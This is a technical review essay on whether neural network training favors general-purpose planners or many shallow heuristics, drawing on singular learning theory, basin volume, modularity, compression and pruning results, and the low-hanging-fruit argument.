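Here γ̃ is the number a link of strength 1 would remove. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a link of strength 0.1 gives 2 log w / log ε = 2 × (−1)/(−4) = 1/2, so γ is half of γ̃. Two links of strength 0.1 therefore remove as many as one link of strength 1. A link of strength 0.01 removes none, because its effect on the loss is too small to matter at that tolerance.

| Strength of link | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
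|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.25 |

At the stricter tolerance, two links of strength 0.1 together carry a penalty of 1.5γ̃, which is more than the penalty for one link of strength 1. Whether a few strong connections are better than several weak ones therefore depends on the tolerance.

The formula gives an average over all tolerances from 1 down to ε. A link of strength 0.1 has no effect at tolerances looser than 0.01 and its full effect at stricter ones. On a logarithmic scale, 0.01 is halfway between 1 and 10⁻⁴, so the link's average effect is half its full effect. The slope λ(ε) at 10⁻⁴ would count the link in full, but the average is more useful for comparing volumes.

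The formula also assumes that the links impose independent constraints and that all links of strength 1 remove about the same number of free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that real constraints are often completely independent, and offer the formula as a rough starting point. They suggest using it to find circuits by dividing a network to minimize the total logarithmic strength of the connections between parts.

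### What the argument leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that modularity lowers the effective parameter count when all else is equal. A modular solution might need more parameters for some other reason, or a task might have no modular solution with low loss. Non-modular solutions could also be so much more numerous that the most degenerate solution overall is usually non-modular. Bushnaq and colleagues say they know of no compelling reason to expect non-modular networks to have an advantage of their own.

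A more serious gap is that the analysis holds fixed the parameters that connect the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out what happens when these parameters vary. Most networks have many such parameters. If two layers of 100 units each split evenly into two modules, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights between the layers connect different modules, and with ten equal modules, 9,000 do.

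A weight between modules can be constrained even when its value is zero. If the unit it comes from is active and the output depends on the unit it leads to, raising the weight passes one module's signal into the other. A modular network has to keep such weights near zero, which may constrain it as much as having to keep them at other values constrains a non-modular network. The argument shows that free directions inside separate modules don't interfere with each other, but not that the network as a whole has more of them.

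### Evidence from trained networks

A direct test would be to train modular and non-modular networks to the same loss on the same task and compare their basin volumes. In a comment on Wentworth's post about general-purpose search, Bushnaq wrote that their group's experiments supported the idea that more modular networks have broader basins, and recalled that penalizing connections also seemed to broaden basins. The comment gives no figures, so it is only weak evidence.

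*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a related prediction, that removing degeneracy from the description of a network should reveal sparse interactions and modules. The method changes the coordinates of each layer, dropping directions in which the activations barely vary and directions that don't affect the next layer. It then aligns the remaining coordinates with the directions that most affect the next layer. The paper used principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they affect later layers.

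The method worked well on five small image classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 60 units, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The new coordinates gave sparser interactions than PCA in every layer of every network. About 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The method also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did. When the researchers corrected the value of this direction using the true labels, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. However, these were weak classifiers, and the researchers expected them to rely on basic heuristics such as hue and brightness.

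Results were mixed for five small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so each frequency might have its own module. The new coordinates were sparser than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the following layer in only three. The modules mostly matched the different frequencies in one network, which the researchers chose as the clearest example. They concluded that their way of finding modules was unreliable.

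The method did much worse on two language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. In GPT2-small, the researchers could use either the new coordinates or PCA to remove 80 to 95 percent of interactions without raising the loss by more than 0.1, which they consider a large rise. The new coordinates had only a slight and noisy advantage over PCA and were no easier to interpret. The researchers found no evidence of modules.

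They suspect that the method failed because it allows at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, whereas language models may represent more. If so, the models could have modules that this method cannot find. The experiments show how well one technique uncovers structure, but they didn't measure basin volume, so they can't show whether a modular network is more degenerate than a non-modular one.

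Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide evidence about reuse. They used the same two quantities, activations and gradients, to estimate loss curvature in the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 and in image classifiers. They then compared how strongly memorized and ordinary data activated directions of higher and lower curvature.

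In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to ordinary text. A single memorized example can produce sharp curvature, but each example does so in a different direction, so the curvature is close to zero when averaged over the data. Directions that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature.

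When Merullo and colleagues removed the flat components, the model reproduced much less memorized text. It also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically. They suggest that arithmetic and recall depend on specialized directions. However, their average curvature also depends on how often the model uses a direction across the data, so a general method for arithmetic could look flat too if the model rarely used it.

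These findings imply that a parameter is less free to vary when many inputs rely on it than when few do. A reusable mechanism might still occupy a larger volume of parameter space than specialized ones, but only if it needs sufficiently fewer parameters.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to move through the flat region around a trained network. The method repeatedly takes a small step in a direction with almost no curvature, then adjusts the weights to restore the original outputs. In image classifiers of different sizes, the share of nearly free directions grew with the width of the network and shrank with the number of categories. It remained large even in the smallest network on the hardest task, which supports the premise that trained networks have many free directions, at least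 for small movements.

Their experiments found very different mechanisms within one connected region of low loss, though they did not test modularity. A network trained to remember three bits originally stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed pattern of activity. After its weights moved through the flat region, its activity drifted continually but stayed within one of eight separate areas, so its outputs stayed correct. In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, changing the weights by 1.3 percent made the internal representations less similar to the original's than an untrained network's were, yet accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point.

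If a planner and a set of rules can also lie in one connected region, the question of which has the larger basin may not be well defined. We would have to decide which parts of the region count as planners and which as sets of rules, then compare their volumes. Huang and colleagues did not look for planners, so we don't know whether the two can be connected in this way.

### Modularity and reuse can favor different solutions

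Bushnaq and colleagues do not compare planners with heuristics. The analysis below applies their argument to that comparison and is not a finding of their paper.

The modularity argument favors independent heuristics because they are highly modular. A rule about red walls and a rule about forks in the corridor need not share any variables, and may interact only where the network combines their outputs to choose a move. A search module, by contrast, needs the layout of the maze, the current position and the destination, and many other parts of the network may rely on the plans it returns. Each variable it shares with the rest of the network can remove free directions.

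Rules that never operate together give the weights further freedom. If one rule's units are always off when another's are on, a weight from the second rule to the first doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data until it grows large enough to switch the first rule on. In the example with ten modules, up to 9,000 of the 10,000 weights could have some of this freedom. A planner that runs on every errand has much less freedom of this kind.

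A rule's internal parameters can also vary somewhat more freely when few errands use the rule. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for network components that affect the output on some inputs but can be removed on others without changing it. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that networks with many free directions on the whole dataset probably have more on each part of it. The learning coefficient averages over all the data, so these additional directions don't count as fully free. But if a rule operates on 1 percent of errands, an error in it adds only 1 percent as much to the average loss as it would if the rule operated on all of them. A link of strength 0.1 reduces the effect of an error by the same factor, since 0.1² = 0.01.

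Reuse can outweigh the loss of free directions from shared variables by reducing the number of parameters the network needs. Suppose a planner has 1,000 effective parameters inside it and shares 40 variables with the rest of the network, each of which removes 5 free directions. The planner then has 1,200 effective parameters in total, while 100 separate rules with 20 each would have 2,000. With these made-up numbers, the planner is more degenerate.

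Now suppose that each rule operates on 1 percent of errands, while the planner runs on all of them. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the rules' infrequent use halves their total effective parameter count to 1,000, which makes them more degenerate than the planner. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it reduces the count by only a quarter, to 1,500, and the planner is more degenerate again. If both solutions start with equal volume at a tolerance of 1, the rules occupy 10⁴⁰⁰ times the planner's volume at 10⁻⁴, while the planner occupies 10¹²⁰⁰ times the rules' volume at 10⁻⁸.

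The modularity argument alone therefore doesn't favor either solution. The outcome depends on how many parameters each one needs, how many variables the planner shares, how often each rule operates and how precisely training distinguishes small differences in loss.

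## Why might a general-purpose optimizer occupy more of parameter space?

The main reason to expect a general-purpose optimizer is that a procedure for finding good answers can be much smaller than a list of those answers. If the procedure constrains fewer parameters than the rules it replaces, it fills more of parameter space. The argument was originally about short programs, and John Wentworth later restated it in terms of parameters.

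### From short programs to free parameters

Hubinger and colleagues observe that some tasks need a complex policy (a rule for choosing actions in every situation), while training tends to favor simple algorithms. A network can meet both demands by storing a search procedure that works out what to do as each situation arises. They describe such a search as a highly compressed version of the policy it produces.

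Their example is a network that has to output a path through one long maze. Suppose the correct path passes 10,000 forks, each with two ways to go. Listing the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that reads any maze from its input and finds a path through it might be 300 characters long, which is 2,400 bits at eight bits per character. A learner that favored short programs could therefore end up with a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

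How much a search saves depends on the task. Chess has a vast number of positions, but looking ahead works in all of them, given some judgment about which moves to examine. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. If a network has to reproduce random labels, there is no general method for it to find.

Hubinger and colleagues were less sure how strongly real training favors short programs. Wentworth proposed parameter volume as the mechanism for this preference, and concluded that training should favor a few general parts over many specialized ones. That conclusion holds only if the architecture can express the general parts and the tasks vary enough to need them.

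Program length and parameter volume are different but related. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) constructs a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions with more volume. A function that fills 1/1,024 of parameter space gets a description of about 10 bits, and one that fills about a millionth gets about 20. With n training examples, the description length of the correct function grows as λ log n, the same term that appears in the free energy.

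Degenerate solutions therefore have short descriptions in the language that the architecture defines. A search that takes 300 characters in an ordinary programming language could be long in the network's language, for example if the network cannot run a loop. Wentworth's argument depends on search being short in the network's language, which neither Wentworth nor Urdshals and colleagues show.

In some architectures, no solution has an advantage in volume. In a discussion of the volume argument with Vladimir Nesov, Ivan Vendrov gave the example of a model that is a single square matrix. Every matrix computes a different function, so each function has exactly one parameter setting. Degeneracy appears when the model multiplies two matrices, as in the networks Watanabe analyzed, because many pairs have the same product.

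### Why one search can serve many goals

One of Wentworth's reasons to expect a reusable search is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder looks for routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento. A procedure that can only plan routes to Seattle cannot do this. Even a network with a single final destination therefore benefits from a search that accepts any destination, because it can reuse that search for every leg. Vendrov agreed in a comment on Wentworth's post, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same search repeatedly.

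An efficient search also needs a "search guide" to determine where to look first. Computer scientists call this a heuristic too, but unlike the shallow rules that compete with the planner, it takes the goal into account. If every goal needed a separately fitted guide, a planner might be no more compact than a set of rules.

General methods for producing guides avoid this problem. The best understood is relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution to guide work on the original. For example, if you remove the walls from a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance can serve as a guide.

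Suppose an agent looking for the fountain can continue from either of two junctions. The first is 4 meters from the start by the route already explored and 9 meters from the fountain in a straight line. The second is 7 meters from the start and 5 from the fountain. The totals are 13 and 12, so the agent explores from the second junction first. Walls can only lengthen a route, so neither total overestimates the length of the best route through that junction. To look for the storeroom instead, the agent measures distances to the storeroom and changes nothing else.

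Relaxation also works on problems without geometry. A busy person planning a trip to the grocery store can first ignore everything except time and find a gap in the calendar, then consider which store is nearby and whether the frozen food will survive the trip home. Leon Lang, another commenter, objected that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because one must already understand the problem to know which constraints to drop. A network also needs parameters for that understanding.

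A network might not need to generate guides, because it can reuse stored ones for different goals. Wentworth observes that guides tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone short of time, finding a free slot first is a good way to plan meetings, vacations and trips to the movies. These goals all face the same limits on time, money and speed. Similarly, a network can store one guide for a maze and use it for every destination there. It can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as how to get from the storeroom to the main corridor.

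Vendrov had argued against learned search in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). In a later comment, Vendrov called Wentworth's point about general-purpose ways of generating guides a strong argument for learned search, and became substantially more inclined to expect it.

However, shallow rules can also share parts. Dozens of rules can use one detector for red walls, so sharing favors the planner only if it saves the planner more parameters than it saves the rules.

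### Unfamiliar situations

Compactness matters only among solutions that already perform well. In another comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis pointed out a more direct pressure toward generality. Agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they cannot have memorized the right response. If failure has serious consequences, selection favors general problem-solving whether or not it is compact. Wentworth agreed that the post had missed this and called it very important.

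In the free energy, nL + λ log n, compactness affects λ, while Ruthenis's pressure affects the loss L. Suppose a set of rules has 1,000 fewer effective parameters than a planner, so its λ is lower by 500. But the rules sometimes fail in new mazes, which raises their loss by 0.001 per example. The planner has the lower free energy once 0.001n exceeds 500 log n, at about 8 million examples. The planner gains this advantage only if new mazes keep appearing during training, because mazes that first appear afterward cannot affect the training loss.

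Hubinger and colleagues have a small model of a similar pressure. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits to whatever task it meets, and divide the rest among N tasks that each need a different policy. Each task then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

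bits. Let P be 10,000 and, for illustration, let f(x) be x². The best choice of x is then N/2, up to the point where the search uses the whole budget.

| Number of tasks | Bits per task from direct tuning | Bits per task from search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that it makes questionable assumptions, including that building a search takes the same training effort regardless of the number of tasks. Because the model concerns training effort rather than parameter volume, its reason for expecting planners in varied environments would apply even if volume had no influence on training.

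### How many tasks make the search smaller?

Suppose a set of heuristics needs 60 fixed parameters for each task, while a search needs 1,000 fixed parameters shared across all tasks, plus 10 per task to specify the goal. With T tasks, the heuristics need 60T fixed parameters and the search needs 1,000 + 10T. The two are equal at 20 tasks, and with more tasks the search needs fewer.

| Tasks | Parameters for heuristics | Parameters for search |
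|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 2,000 |

At 100 tasks, the search has 4,000 fewer effective parameters, so its λ is lower by 2,000. Each time the loss tolerance shrinks tenfold, the ratio of the search's volume to the heuristics' volume grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰.

These numbers are invented, and the break-even point is sensitive to them. It equals the fixed number of parameters the search needs divided by the number it saves per task, here 1,000/50, or 20 tasks. If the heuristics share enough parts that each new task adds only 15 parameters, the search saves only 5 per task and the break-even point rises to 200 tasks. If each new task adds 10 parameters or fewer to the heuristics, the search never becomes smaller than they are.

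The example also assumes that every fixed parameter is equally constrained, although parameters that matter on only a few errands can vary more freely. With T equally common tasks, each task's own parameters matter on 1/T of errands. Discounting them by the earlier method, at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, moves the break-even point from 20 tasks to about 32.

The example also favors the search by assuming that both solutions reach the same loss and by ignoring how much computation a search needs. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation, which may be too little to run the search. On the other hand, if the goal is part of the input, the search may need no extra parameters for a new task.

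### Storing guidance for hard problems

*The (Un)Scalability of Informed Heuristic Function Estimation in NP-Hard Search Problems* (Pendurkar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a network must be to output the exact cost of reaching the goal from any state of a puzzle. Given these exact costs, the standard route-finding algorithm A* follows a cheapest path and never explores a wrong turn.

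They proved that for NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems whose solutions are easy to check, the circuits that compute these numbers must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that polynomial-sized circuits cannot solve all such problems, which is widely believed but unproved. If polynomial-sized circuits could compute these numbers, A* could use them to solve the problems quickly, which would contradict that assumption.

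Pendurkar and colleagues also trained networks on three puzzles: sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, and rearranging stacks of blocks. For each puzzle size, they looked for the smallest network that could fit a fixed sample of states and costs. The number of parameters needed rose quickly with puzzle size, even when they allowed larger errors. For pancakes and tours, it stopped rising once the networks could memorize the sample, but errors on new states kept growing. Pendurkar and colleagues caution that these experiments do not confirm the theorem, partly because training may not find the smallest possible network.

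This supports part of the compression argument. The A* program stays the same length as the puzzle grows, while exact stored guidance grows rapidly. But the theorem applies to every circuit, including one that searches in a fixed number of steps. A planner can avoid the limit only by running longer on harder problems, which not every network can do.

The theorem also concerns exact guidance, but rough guidance is often good enough. Pendurkar and colleagues point to DeepCubeA, a program that solves Rubik's Cube by combining a hand-written search with a learned estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate is biased, but the program examines fewer states than one that uses the best specialized guides. Combining search with a learned estimate can therefore be more practical than pure search or perfect stored guidance.

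### If so many parameters are free, why can't we remove them?

If large networks have many free parameters, engineers should be able to distill them, that is, train much smaller networks to imitate them. Vendrov objected that in 2022 the practical limit seemed to be a reduction in size of about a factor of two. Bushnaq replied, in part, that free directions need not line up with weights one can remove.

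For example, rescaling a ReLU unit changes its incoming and outgoing weights together but never brings either to zero, so we cannot use this free direction to delete either weight.

This reply works better for pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network, than for distillation, which can use completely different weights. But a distilled network may also perform poorly because training failed to find the best weights for it.

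For example, *SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compressed a language model from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion by pruning it and then training what remained to imitate the original. The original averaged 82.7 on eight benchmarks, and the compressed model averaged 73.5. A model of the same smaller design, trained from random weights with the same training budget, averaged only 61.7. The design cannot be what limited that score, because the same design scored almost 12 points higher when training started from the pruned weights.

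Compression can go much further on a narrow task. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) describes a model with two billion parameters that answered 81.4 percent of questions about long videos correctly. A model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same worked examples, scored 85.7 percent. The developers had reduced the smaller model from 2.2 billion parameters by removing those that represented vocabulary the task did not need, which did not change its scores for the remaining vocabulary.

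Broad abilities are harder to preserve, especially when retraining is limited. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models. After retraining, the models generally kept about 80 percent or more of their performance on multiple-choice tests, but mostly less than 65 percent on tasks that required writing out an answer, such as mathematics and coding. One model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 79.3 to 0.9 percent and recovered only to 51.5 percent after retraining on such problems.

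Other recent work also finds sharp limits on how much can be pruned. In *TAP* (2026), the success of small shopping agents dropped steeply once about 30 percent of the channels in their feed-forward layers had been removed. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang and Lange, 2026) found that ordinary dense models degrade sharply after only a little pruning. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts on each input, tolerate much more.

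Vendrov's factor of two is thus too low for narrow tasks and for some large mixture-of-experts models, but it seems about right, or even too high, for dense models that must keep broad abilities. Nobody in these studies came close to shrinking a general model a hundredfold without loss.

Storing each weight less precisely is a better test of degeneracy than deleting weights, because it does not require free directions to line up with individual weights. Urdshals and colleagues estimate that a network with d parameters needs about

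(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε. At a tolerance of about 0.001, a network with no degeneracy has λ = d/2 and needs 5 bits per weight. If λ is ten times lower, the average falls to half a bit. The network can be highly compressible even if no single weight is removable.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This is encouraging, but both quantities generally rose during training, so they might have moved together for some other reason. When the researchers removed attention heads instead, the results were too irregular to compare with λ.

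They also note that the limits of compression depend on the data, and that much of a language model's capacity goes to memorization. A model could contain a small planner and a very large store of facts. The facts would make the model hard to compress, but we still would not know whether the planner needed fewer parameters than the rules it replaced. The distillation objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that most of a large model's parameters are free, but only weak evidence against compact planners.

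### Compact solutions that do not search

Even if training favors compact solutions, it need not favor planners. Vendrov gives the example of a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. Another is Gauss–Jordan elimination, a short procedure that solves systems of linear equations directly. A few rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. A lookup rule, a formula and a planner can all be compact, and which is smallest depends on the task.

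Vendrov expects that search could win out over heuristics in randomized mazes, where few regularities offer a shortcut. But a maze can also have a compact solution that doesn't use search. If the entrance and exit are both on the outer wall, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will always get from one to the other. This rule is shorter than a path-finding program, and following it doesn't require comparing plans or representing the destination.

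Wall-following can lead the walker down many dead ends. If training rewards only getting out of the maze, it can still match a planner's score with fewer parameters. The planner scores better when training also penalizes long routes, which may justify its extra parameters.

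## Why might many shallow heuristics occupy more of it, or be found first?

People who expect training to produce heuristics often conflate two claims. The first is that a set of rules may fill more of parameter space than an equally good planner, because its parameters need less precision. The second is that training may find the rules sooner, because each rule lowers the loss as soon as it works. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the other, since training could find the rules first even if the planner filled more of the space.

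### Tolerance for error

The break-even count of 20 tasks assumed that every fixed parameter needs the same precision, but a planner's parameters may need more. A small error in how a planner adds up distances can carry through every later step and affect every errand, whereas a small error in the rule about red walls makes the mouse go wrong only at red walls.

No author appears to have set out this argument in full, so what follows is a reconstruction. Suppose a parameter can take any value in an interval of length 1, and shifting it by δ raises the loss by s²δ². The number s is the parameter's sensitivity. The loss stays below ε only while δ is smaller than √ε/s, so the parameter has to stay in a window of about that width. Its cost in bits is

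log₂(s/√ε),

where each bit halves the volume. A parameter whose sensitivity is below √ε can go anywhere in the interval and costs nothing.

In the 20-task example, the heuristics need 60 parameters per task, while the search needs 1,000 shared parameters plus 10 per task. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a parameter with a sensitivity of 1 costs 6.6 bits. Now suppose the search runs through five steps that each double any error. Its shared parameters are then 2⁵ = 32 times as sensitive and cost 11.6 bits each. The heuristics cost about 399 bits per task, while the search costs about 11,644 bits plus 66 per task. The two are equal at about 35 tasks instead of 20. (If the parameters that specify each task's goal are also 32 times as sensitive, the figure is about 41.)

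The effect is weaker when training can resolve smaller differences in loss.

| Loss tolerance | Bits per parameter, s = 1 | Bits per parameter, s = 32 | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.3 | 8.3 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 11.6 | 35 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 13.3 | 18.3 | 28 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 26.6 | 31.6 | 24 |

The extra sensitivity reduces the search's log-volume by 5 bits per shared parameter at every tolerance, or 5,000 bits in total. At 20 tasks, where both solutions have 1,200 parameters, the heuristics therefore have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times the volume. But each parameter reduces the volume more as the tolerance tightens, so with more than 20 tasks the search eventually has the larger volume because it has fewer parameters. Sensitivity is one of the constants that drop out of λ, and it matters only because real training stops at a finite tolerance.

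Adjusting for how few tasks each rule operates on favors the rules further. This adjustment alone raises the break-even point from 20 tasks to about 32. Combined with the search's extra sensitivity, it raises the break-even point to about 64.

Merullo and colleagues found more curvature in directions that many inputs use, which is some evidence that shared parameters are more sensitive. The factor of 32 is invented, though, and a real planner might do much better. If each step halved earlier errors instead of doubling them, repeating the same error at every step would have at most twice the effect of making it once. Small errors also don't necessarily change which option a planner picks. If it is choosing between junctions with totals of 13 and 12, it still picks the right one when each total is off by 0.4.

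Vaintrob has suggested measurements that could help settle this. *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* treats the learning coefficient at a given precision as a measure of the efficiency of a circuit, a part of the network that does one job. *Memorization-generalization in practice* predicts that in simple networks, the measured coefficient will stay mostly flat as the noise increases, then change abruptly when the noise wipes out a circuit. Measuring the coefficient this way in a network known to contain both a planner and rules would show which of them tolerates more error.

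### Programs that correct their own errors

The closest support for the volume claim comes from work on a different kind of program, the Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that follows a table of instructions. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) let each entry in the table be misread with some probability and use these probabilities as the parameters. An ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space and has a learning coefficient.

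Suppose d kinds of misreading are possible, and the program still gives the right answers after any C of them. Murfet and Troiani prove that

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With no error correction, the bound is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. If the program still gives the right output after any single misreading, the bound falls to d/4. At least two misreadings are then needed to change the output, so the chance of a wrong answer grows like the square of the error probability, and the loss grows like the fourth power of the error probability. The loss w⁴ had a λ of 1/4 for the same reason.

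One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Thirty kinds of misreading are possible. On six short test strings, 24 of them never change the answer when they happen once. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, compared with the general bound of 12. Many of these errors are harmless because the machine never uses the affected instruction on those strings.

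The theorem is significantly limited because it covers only a chosen set of errors. No later step can repair a mistake in writing the final answer, and the error-correcting machinery can itself fail. That machinery also takes up instructions, which may raise the learning coefficient elsewhere. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim about λ when every kind of error is possible.

They also analyze a program that sorts its inputs into two classes and handles each class with its own set of instructions. An error in one set cannot affect the inputs that the other set handles. According to the volume claim, separate rules have this property too. But both classes depend on the sorting instructions, and a network of rules has a similar weak point if it has to decide which rule applies.

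Keeping rules separate can also make them less degenerate. Murfet and Troiani show that the curvature is degenerate when errors in different instructions have overlapping effects that can cancel. If two weights in a planner matter only through their sum, we can raise one and lower the other without changing the planner's behavior. Two weights in rules for different errands cannot compensate for each other this way. Errors in a planner's parameters affect all errands, which makes the planner more sensitive to each parameter but also gives the errors more chances to cancel.

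Planners can also correct errors. A planner that replans at every junction can recover from a wrong turn, whereas a fixed rule may repeat it. Murfet's earlier post *Simple versus Short* similarly suggests that a reinforcement learning agent with effective control of its environment might correct its own errors as it goes and so get by with a simpler policy. Murfet suggests that this could link simplicity, in the Bayesian sense, to goal-directed behavior, which would favor planners, but adds that nobody knows whether neural network training favors error correction at all.

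### Sensitivity to inputs

Several papers report that "sensitive" functions are rare in parameter space. Sensitivity here means how often the output changes when one bit of the input flips. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) drew transformer parameters at random and found that they mostly gave functions of very low sensitivity. This bias was stronger than in LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network.

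Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input sit at isolated points in parameter space, where a small change in the weights gives a noticeably different function.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, looked at how many input strings give the same output whichever single bit is flipped. If a function has too few such strings, the transformers that compute it on arbitrarily long inputs fill zero volume of parameter space. Parity (whether the number of ones is even) is one of these functions, because every flip changes the answer. Another is the function that returns the first bit, which is about as shallow as a rule can be, because flipping that bit always changes the output.

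Majority vote, which checks whether a string has more ones than zeros, has exponentially many insensitive strings. Transformers learned it reliably in the experiments, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies positive volume in parameter space. So a rule that relies on one decisive cue can be at a disadvantage to one that adds up many weak cues. This favors voting heuristics over both long chains of reasoning and single shallow rules.

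It is only indirect evidence about planners, because a planner and a set of rules that make the same moves in every training maze can differ in input sensitivity only on mazes outside the training set. Planning also isn't necessarily very sensitive to changes in the maze, since blocking a corridor far from the best route usually leaves the route unchanged.

### Picking the low-hanging fruit

Training might find shallow heuristics first because gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss. In 2023, Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery argued that training therefore takes the easiest available improvement and builds on it, even if starting over would lead to a simpler solution. They call this preference the "low-hanging fruit prior" and expect it to produce combinations of shallow circuits and heuristics.

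Their example compares two ways of reaching the same loss. One uses two circuits, which each need 10 correct parameters and each lower the loss on their own. The other uses a single algorithm that needs 15 correct parameters and doesn't lower the loss until all 15 are correct.

Suppose each parameter takes one bit to specify, and a learner guesses at random. It needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 guesses to find one of the circuits. Finding that circuit lowers the loss, so the learner keeps it and needs about 1,024 more guesses to find the other, for a total of about 2,000. Finding the single algorithm takes about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, guesses.

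However, the pair fixes 20 bits and the single algorithm only 15, so the single algorithm has 2⁵ = 32 times the volume. A learner that sampled solutions in proportion to their volume would find it 32 times as often as the pair. The example supports the claim about reachability, but on volume it favors the single algorithm.

The pair's advantage also depends on each circuit being useful alone. If neither lowered the loss until both were in place, the learner would need about a million (2²⁰) guesses, and the single algorithm would be easier to find. Gradient descent also doesn't guess at random. Vaintrob and Panickssery acknowledge that how easily training finds a circuit depends on the shape of the loss around it as well as the number of parameters.

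*a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* makes a similar argument. It describes two craters in a loss landscape that look identical near the bottom, but a valley leads into one of them, so water from a much larger area drains into it. The valley represents a path along which training can build a solution in stages, where fixing one parameter lowers the loss and makes it worthwhile to fix the next. The post estimates that such a path makes a solution exponentially easier to reach than an equally complex one without it.

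The post connects this to leap complexity, which measures the largest number of new inputs that a learner has to combine at once. Suppose each input is +1 or −1. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, because knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the product. The longer formula is easier to learn because the learner's predictions improve with each term it learns.

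A discussion in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* describes an extreme case, in which a network must work out which of its inputs feed an exclusive-or. With 20 inputs there are about a million possible subsets, and a guess that is wrong by one input predicts no better than chance. Networks struggle with this even though a little linear algebra finds the subset from a few dozen examples. So a short solution can be very hard to reach by small steps. It can also occupy little volume in parameter space, as parity over long inputs does in transformers, and we can't tell which obstacle was responsible just from a network's failure to learn it.

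Whether planners are hard to reach depends on whether a partly built planner is useful. A route planner that cannot yet read the destination may not help at all, while the rule "turn left at the red wall" helps immediately. But a map of the corridors could improve the existing rules before any planning, and looking one junction ahead could help before looking two ahead does. I think the reachability claim depends mainly on this question, and the guessing example assumes an answer by making the single algorithm all-or-nothing.

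Simon Pepin Lehalleur, who works on singular learning theory, replied that the crater argument is mostly compatible with that theory. In this view, the geometry of the loss still controls how circuits develop, but researchers may have to study the effective loss for each circuit, given the others already present. The argument does rule out treating the whole of training as one draw from a Bayesian learner.

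### Digits with redundant patterns

In *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, Vaintrob and Panickssery tested the idea with images that are each the average of a handwritten digit and a random black-and-white pattern. Both carry the same label from 0 to 9, so a network could in principle get the label from either one. They chose the patterns so that classifying by digit and classifying by pattern needed roughly the same number of effective parameters, on the order of 100.

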